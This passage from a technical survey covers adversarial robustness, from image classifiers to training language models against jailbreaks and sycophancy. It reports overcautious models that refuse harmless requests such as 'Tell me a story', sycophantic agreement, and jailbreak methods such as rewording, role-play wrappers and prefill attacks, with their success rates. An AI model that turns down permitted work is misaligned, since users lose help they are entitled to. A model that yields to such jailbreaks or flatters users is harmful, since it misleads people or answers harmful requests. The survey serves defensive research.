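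They tested five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. The attacks changed the actual text of requests, either by adding text found through an automated search or by rewording them. CAT made every model more robust on average, but rewording still often succeeded against two of them. On one model, rewording succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. Training with CAPO but without perturbations brought no improvement, so the gain came from the perturbations and not just from further training on refusals.

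One model trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests, but each test used only 40 requests. Zero successes in 40 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

Robust training slightly lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those tests miss some of the damage because they are often run without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. The model trained with R2D2 still scored well on them but refused "Tell me a story" in a chat. It answered when the request began with "Could you please", but the same polite wording also made it answer a harmful request. It had apparently learned to refuse commands phrased like those in its training data, a shortcut similar to BiDAF ignoring the last sentence. Models trained with CAT or CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests. A larger radius made CAPO models more robust but less useful,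 and some settings produced a robust model with no useful abilities.

Added or reworded text lies far outside these small balls, so it is unclear why training within them should protect against it. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under one of the text attacks. But their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models, so the link is plausible but rests on little data. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) looks for an explanation in the theory of how models learn from examples in their prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models with 70 billion parameters or more, so their results don't show how well the method works at that size.

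## Rotations, mixed norms, paraphrases and other transformations outside the set

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training chat models on small embedding changes also protected them against reworded requests, which lie far outside the set used in training. Image classifiers seldom gain as much protection outside their training perturbations. A classifier can withstand small pixel changes and still misclassify a rotated photograph, and l_∞ training sometimes makes such errors more common.

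### Small rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied an attacker who can only rotate an image and shift it. Such an attacker chooses three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu and v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

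In the experiments, an attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. With only three numbers to choose, the attacker can try a grid of combinations. Five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles give 775 versions of each image.

| Data | Training | Unaltered | Random transformation | Worst on the grid |
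|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | l_∞ adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Worst of 10 transformations | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | l_∞ adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random transformations | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of 10 transformations | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
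| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random transformations | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst of 10 transformations | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, l_∞ training raised accuracy on the grid by only about three points and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy on the grid from 26.0% to 1.2%. Combining rotations and shifts with l_∞ noise lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, so Engstrom and colleagues regard the two weaknesses as largely independent.

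Rotating an image also cuts off its corners, which might explain some of the errors. But the grid still reduced an ordinary classifier to 6.6% accuracy when the CIFAR-10 images were padded with enough black that nothing was lost.

Gradient attacks work badly for rotations and shifts. Projected gradient descent with 200 steps left the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random transformations and keeping the worst left it with 20.1%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and a gradient search gets stuck on one of them. Mądry and colleagues had found that searches from different starting points in an l_p ball ended with similar losses.

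The last kind of training in the table therefore uses the random search for its inner maximization. Each time an image comes up, it tries ten transformations and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues also classified each test image by a vote among the classifier's predictions on several random transformations of it. With both methods and a slightly wider range of transformations in training, accuracy on the grid reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

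### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that training on all the attacks together can't always work. Joint training is a natural thing to try if each kind of robustness needs its own training.

In their example, the label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, their sum has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

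An l_∞ attacker with a radius of 2η = 0.04 can move every weak feature to the other class's average. The sum then averages −200y, but x₀ changes by at most 0.04. An l_1 attacker with a radius of 2 can reverse x₀ by changing it from 1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2. A classifier that uses x₀ is therefore robust to the l_∞ attack, and one that uses the sum is robust to the l_1 attack.

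No classifier can do well against both attacks. After the l_∞ attack, a positive example has x₀ = 1 with probability p₀, and its weak features average −η. A negative example has the same distribution after the l_1 attacker reverses its x₀. The two examples have opposite labels, so any classifier's error rate, averaged over both attacks, is at least one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

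Rotations and shifts conflict with l_∞ noise in a similar way. The l_∞ attack forces the classifier to rely on x₀, but an attacker who can move x₀ can hide it among the weak features. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction gives 49 possible positions. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the theorem's distributions are much simpler than real images, so it doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

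They then tested two ways of training on several attacks. One trains on only the most damaging example the attacks find for each image, and the other trains on the examples from all the attacks. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly under both l_∞ attacks of radius 4/255 and l_1 attacks of radius 2000/255, or about 7.8.

| Training | l_∞ and l_1 | l_∞ and rotations or shifts |
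|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l_∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both attacks, all examples | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both attacks, worst example | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on both attacks helps. But a network trained only on l_1 attacks withstands 66.2% of them, so a network that matched each single-attack network on its own attack could have reached 66.2% in the middle column. The best network trained on several attacks fell about five points short. These networks classified all their training examples correctly, so they had learned defences that didn't carry over to new images.

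On MNIST, a network trained on l_∞, l_1 and l_2 attacks had only about 50% robust accuracy, although it had appeared much more robust when tested with gradient attacks. The cause was that the network set faint pixels to zero, the same thresholding that Mądry and colleagues had found in their own MNIST network. An l_1 or l_2 attacker can fool the network by brightening a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so gradient attacks miss these changes. Attacks that don't use gradients found them.

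An attacker can also mix perturbation types within one image, spending a share β of the budget on one and 1 − β on the other. For a linear classifier with weights w, an l_∞ change of radius ε lowers the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, and an l_1 change of radius ρ by at most ρ max|w_i|. The mixture lowers it by at most

βε‖w‖₁ + (1 − β)ρ max|w_i|,

which is a weighted average of the two and so never exceeds the larger. Neural networks behaved much like this, with accuracy falling only from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker could mix l_∞ and l_1 changes. The argument doesn't apply to rotations. Mixing rotations and shifts with l_∞ noise reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though the networks had trained on both.

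### Unforeseen attacks and common corruptions

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built new attacks that optimize artificial fog, snow, wavy stripes or JPEG compression errors to fool the model. Training on one or several kinds of distortion generally failed to protect against kinds left out of training. They also found that testing with several l_p norms gives largely redundant information, and recommended a more varied set of attacks.

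Ordinary image damage can also be harmful, even without an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of such damage, including noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast. Adversarial training helps with some of these and hurts with others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, attribute the difference to spatial frequency. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, so it handles noise better. But the network then relies more on broad areas of light and dark, so it handles fog and reduced contrast worse, because they alter those areas.

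According to Talluri, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even for models that did well on average.

Talluri tested ten RobustBench models, all trained against l_∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Their average accuracy across several norms was 12.3 percentage points below their l_∞ accuracy, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the detailed results that gap is 11.2 points.

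Accuracy was consistently lowest under l_1 attacks. This is expected, since an l_1 attacker with a radius of 1 can turn a single pixel value from black to white, a far larger change than an l_∞ radius of 8/255 allows. The drops are good evidence that an l_∞ score is a poor predictor of robustness under other norms, but their size depends on the radii chosen, and Talluri's l_1 radii ranged from 1 to 10.

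### Perceptual and learned perturbation sets

Instead of adding attacks one by one, a researcher can look for a single set that better matches what people see. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measure the distance between two images by comparing how a neural network responds to them. If φ(x) is the vector of the network's normalized activations for image x, the perturbation set is

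B(x) = { x′ : ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε }.

The activations describe edges, textures and shapes, so this set can include a slight warp or change of colour that alters many pixels. In a study with human viewers, the distance agreed reasonably well with how noticeable the changes were.

Searching the set is harder than searching an l_p ball, because clipping each pixel doesn't bring an image back into the set. One of their attacks adds a penalty to the loss when the distance exceeds ε. Training on the resulting images gave more than twice the next best model's accuracy against the union of five other attacks, none of which were used in training. Adversarial training still gives no guarantee, however. The distance also comes from a neural network, so it may be small for two images that people would not consider similar.

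Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the perturbation set from pairs of images, an original x and an altered version x̃. One of their datasets has photographs of the same indoor scenes under different lighting. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder summarizes the difference between the two images in a short vector z, and a generator g is trained to recreate x̃ from x and z. The training objective favors accurate reconstruction and keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal.

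Once trained, the generator defines a perturbation set for a new image without needing an altered version of it:

B(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

The radius limits the vector z instead of the pixels. For lighting, a small change in z might dim one side of the room and brighten the other. The set should contain a close match for each real altered image, and most of the images in it should be plausible. Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained autoencoder of this kind meets mathematical versions of both requirements.

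Because z is a vector in an l_2 ball, the older methods work on it. Projected gradient descent can search for the worst z, and randomized smoothing can add noise to z and certify the prediction for every z within some radius. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply if a real lamp casts a shadow that the generator can't draw. Test data are needed to check whether the generator covers real lighting.

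### Typos, insertions and paraphrases

A substitution set lists the allowed words for each position in a text, and many ordinary rewordings don't fit that format. "In May we visited Rome" means the same as "We visited Rome in May", but the word at every position is different. A substitution set containing both sentences would need to allow "In" and "We" as the first word, "May" and "visited" as the second, and so on. It would then contain 32 texts, nearly all of them nonsense, such as "In visited we in Rome", and a robust classifier would have to give them all the same label.

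Inserting a word causes a similar problem because it shifts every later word by one position. Substitution sets cover only some misspellings. Huang and colleagues could certify a model against replaced characters by treating each character as a position, but a dropped or doubled letter changes the length of the text. Misspelled words also tend to be missing from the vocabulary, so a word-based model has no embedding for them.

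*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested translation systems on scrambled letters, keyboard typos and real human mistakes. Each kind of noise greatly reduced translation quality, though human readers can understand much of such text. Training on noisy text helped mainly against the same kind of noise, and training on artificial errors did not protect a system against natural ones. Training on a mixture of kinds gave broader protection.

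They also tried representing each word by the average of its characters' vectors, which is the same whatever order the letters are in. This protects completely against scrambling, but it gives "form" and "from" the same representation and doesn't protect against wrong letters.

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network to paraphrase sentences to fit a chosen grammatical structure, such as one that starts with a subordinate clause. They made the training pairs by translating sentences into another language and back. Some of the paraphrases fooled classifiers for sentiment and for whether one sentence implies another, and adding such paraphrases to the classifiers' training data made them more robust to changes in structure.

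Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for simple rules that change a model's answers on many inputs, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun or doubling a question mark. People reviewed the rules, which is far easier than checking every rewritten text, and discarded those that changed the meaning. Retraining on text rewritten with the remaining rules removed many of the errors without lowering accuracy.

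None of this work gives a guarantee like that of Jia and colleagues. A paraphrase generator produces samples from a set that nobody has specified, so testing on them can reveal errors but can't show that there are no others.

### How current language models respond to rewording

The wording of a question still affects large language models' answers, even though their training data includes typos and varied phrasing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several from the Qwen 3 family, on factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed any that were too close to the original or seemed to ask something else. The models always produced their most likely answer, so random variation could not explain differences between answers.

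Average accuracy changed little, typically by 0 to 5 points, but answers to individual questions changed much more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 2.3 points lower when graded on its most common answer across the paraphrases than when graded on its answer to the original question. But the two answers got different grades on 21.8% of questions, and on 39.8% the grade varied within the set of paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern with added text, where gains on some questions hid losses on others.

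Faghih and colleagues also measure how often a model is right on every version of a question, which they call reliable capability. This is robust accuracy over a small perturbation set, and an upper bound on robust accuracy over all possible paraphrases. They compare it with how often a model is right on at least one version, and take the gap as evidence that models often contain knowledge that doesn't show up consistently in their answers. A model whose guesses vary between versions would also do well on the second measure, so that measure probably overstates the models' knowledge.

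Flawed paraphrases may account for some of the errors. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, so a few per cent of the paraphrases may have changed the question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, average accuracy was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on paraphrases for all 13 models. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points and the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B lost 4.4, as might happen if some paraphrases left out a detail that every model needed. When scored on its most common answer, GPT-4.1 lost only 0.4 points. However, stricter checks with several judges did not change the paper's conclusions.

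Formatting can have larger effects. Faghih and colleagues cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial changes to a prompt's format shifted accuracy by up to 76 points. That was the largest shift in the study, and the models it tested are now old, so it doesn't represent a typical change today. In *RoParQ* (2025), a benchmark of paraphrased multiple-choice questions, larger models were usually more robust, but their results still varied between paraphrases.

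Some behaviours seem stable under rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) reports how often models put a particular subject first when choosing between outcomes. In four models, rewording 262 prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in that rate, but the paper warns that other kinds of rewording could still have an effect.

### Consistency training

If a model should answer a prompt and its rewritten version in the same way, a developer can train it directly to do so. *Position* (2026) argues that such self-consistency should be a general training goal, because models still change their answers in response to phrasing, irrelevant details about the user and misleading hints.

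*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) applied this idea to sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and to jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the model often behaves well on a clean prompt x, such as a plain question, but badly on a wrapped prompt x′, which adds the user's opinion or a role-playing story.

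One of their methods, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. Before training begins, the model answers the clean prompt. Training then teaches it to give that answer, y, to the wrapped prompt by minimizing

−log p_θ(y | x′).

This loss is closely related to the second term of TRADES, which penalizes the difference between a model's predictions on the original and altered inputs. Let p₀ be the model before training. If y is a random sample from p₀'s answers to x, the average BCT loss is

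KL( p₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x′) ) + H( p₀(· | x) ),

where H is the entropy of the original answers and doesn't depend on θ. Suppose the model refuses the clean request with probability 0.9 and the wrapped one with probability 0.2, and otherwise complies. The average loss is 1.47, of which 0.33 is entropy and 1.15 is divergence. Only the divergence can fall, and it reaches zero when the model also refuses the wrapped request with probability 0.9.

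In TRADES, both predictions change during training, so only the ordinary classification loss stops the model from giving every input the same answer. BCT instead compares the model with a fixed copy of itself, so a constant answer wouldn't minimize the loss. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained only to give matching predictions for paraphrased questions learned to answer "Yes" to all of them, until a term for accuracy was added.

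TRADES also searches for the worst altered input at every step, whereas BCT uses wrapped prompts prepared in advance. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases where the original model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples. This method searches against the original model only once, as did the data augmentation that failed to make Alzantot and colleagues' review classifier more robust. A method closer to TRADES is possible, and *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) mentions earlier work that penalized the divergence between a model's outputs on differently worded prompts.

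The second method that Irpan and colleagues tested, activation consistency training (ACT), compares the model's internal activations instead of its answers. If h(x) is the vector of activations at one layer and one position, ACT minimizes the average over layers and positions of

‖h_θ(x′) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The idea came from an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, in which copying the clean prompt's activations into the wrapped prompt raised the share of answers that avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

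The table shows the jailbreak results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model trained. The two right-hand columns give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. DPO trains the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
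|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Refusals from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped most of the attacks, which included some types absent from its training data. It also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, up from 2%. These rates are imprecise because the two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the refusals.

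The two consistency methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 67.8% to 79.5%, and ACT raised it to 80.1%. Gemini started higher, at 86.0%, and BCT raised its share to 89.2%.

Irpan and colleagues argue that a model's own fresh answers make better training data than old ones. Their sycophancy results strongly support this: training Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 cut its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 90.3% to 66.4%. The jailbreak results are mixed. Training on refusals from the previous Gemini protected the model somewhat less than BCT did, but left it more likely to answer harmless requests.

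*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to other internal targets and other kinds of attack, including the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help. BCT eliminated the effect of prefill attacks on harmful requests, but the methods that match internal activations did not help. Those methods compare the parts that two prompts share, and a prefill attack leaves the prompt unchanged.

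They also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B on one problem helps with others. BCT on jailbreaks reduced a measure of sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42. But BCT against frustrated behaviour, which teaches a model to stay calm and keep helping after repeated rejection, raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse.

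In the same comparison, BCT on jailbreaks did not reduce their success rate on ClearHarm, which was 49% before training and 51% after. Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model family and size. The different starting rates suggest that the attacks were not the same, and Gautam and colleagues trained only small added adapters. Until someone explains the difference, the large reduction is better evidence about the DeepMind setup than about BCT in general.

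Consistency training assumes that the right response to a wrapped prompt is the model's response to the clean one, much as every perturbation set assumes that a perturbed input keeps its label. If the response to the clean prompt is bad, training spreads it to more prompts. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could become consistently unsafe, and Gautam and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can entrench misbehaviour. A wrapper may also contain information that should change the response. If a user adds that they are allergic to nuts, for example, the model should no longer recommend a recipe that contains them.

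### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) questioned whether small perturbations are a security problem. They looked for a realistic situation in which an attacker must start from a given image and change it too slightly for anyone to notice, and found no compelling one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Someone uploading a banned video can crop it, add a border or change its colours, as long as it stays watchable.

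Many attackers can also choose which input to start from. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of ordinary photographs, an attacker who tries 100 unrelated ones has a 63% chance of finding an error without altering any of them. A defence that improves robustness within an l_p ball but raises the ordinary error rate could therefore help this attacker. Gilmer and colleagues want papers that claim to improve security to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They accept small perturbations as an abstract research problem, provided nobody presents it as a realistic threat.

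The usual reply is that a small, well-defined set is a necessary first test. An attacker who can make any change that preserves the label can also make the tiny ones, and robust accuracy over a larger set can't exceed robust accuracy over a smaller set inside it. A model that fails within a radius of 8/255 therefore can't be robust to a less restricted attacker. Precise sets also make it possible to prove robustness, and they let researchers show that some defences only hid their gradients. If the attacker had been vaguely defined, the designers of those defences could have argued that the successful attacks weren't allowed.

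This is a good argument for testing on small sets, but a weaker one for training on them. Training a model to pass a necessary test is progress only if it doesn't make the model worse elsewhere, and l_∞ training on MNIST made the classifier far more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Gilmer and colleagues' objection is strongest for language models, because people who write jailbreaks have no reason to stay close to the original request. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained on whole role-playing stories, which required giving up a precise description of the set.
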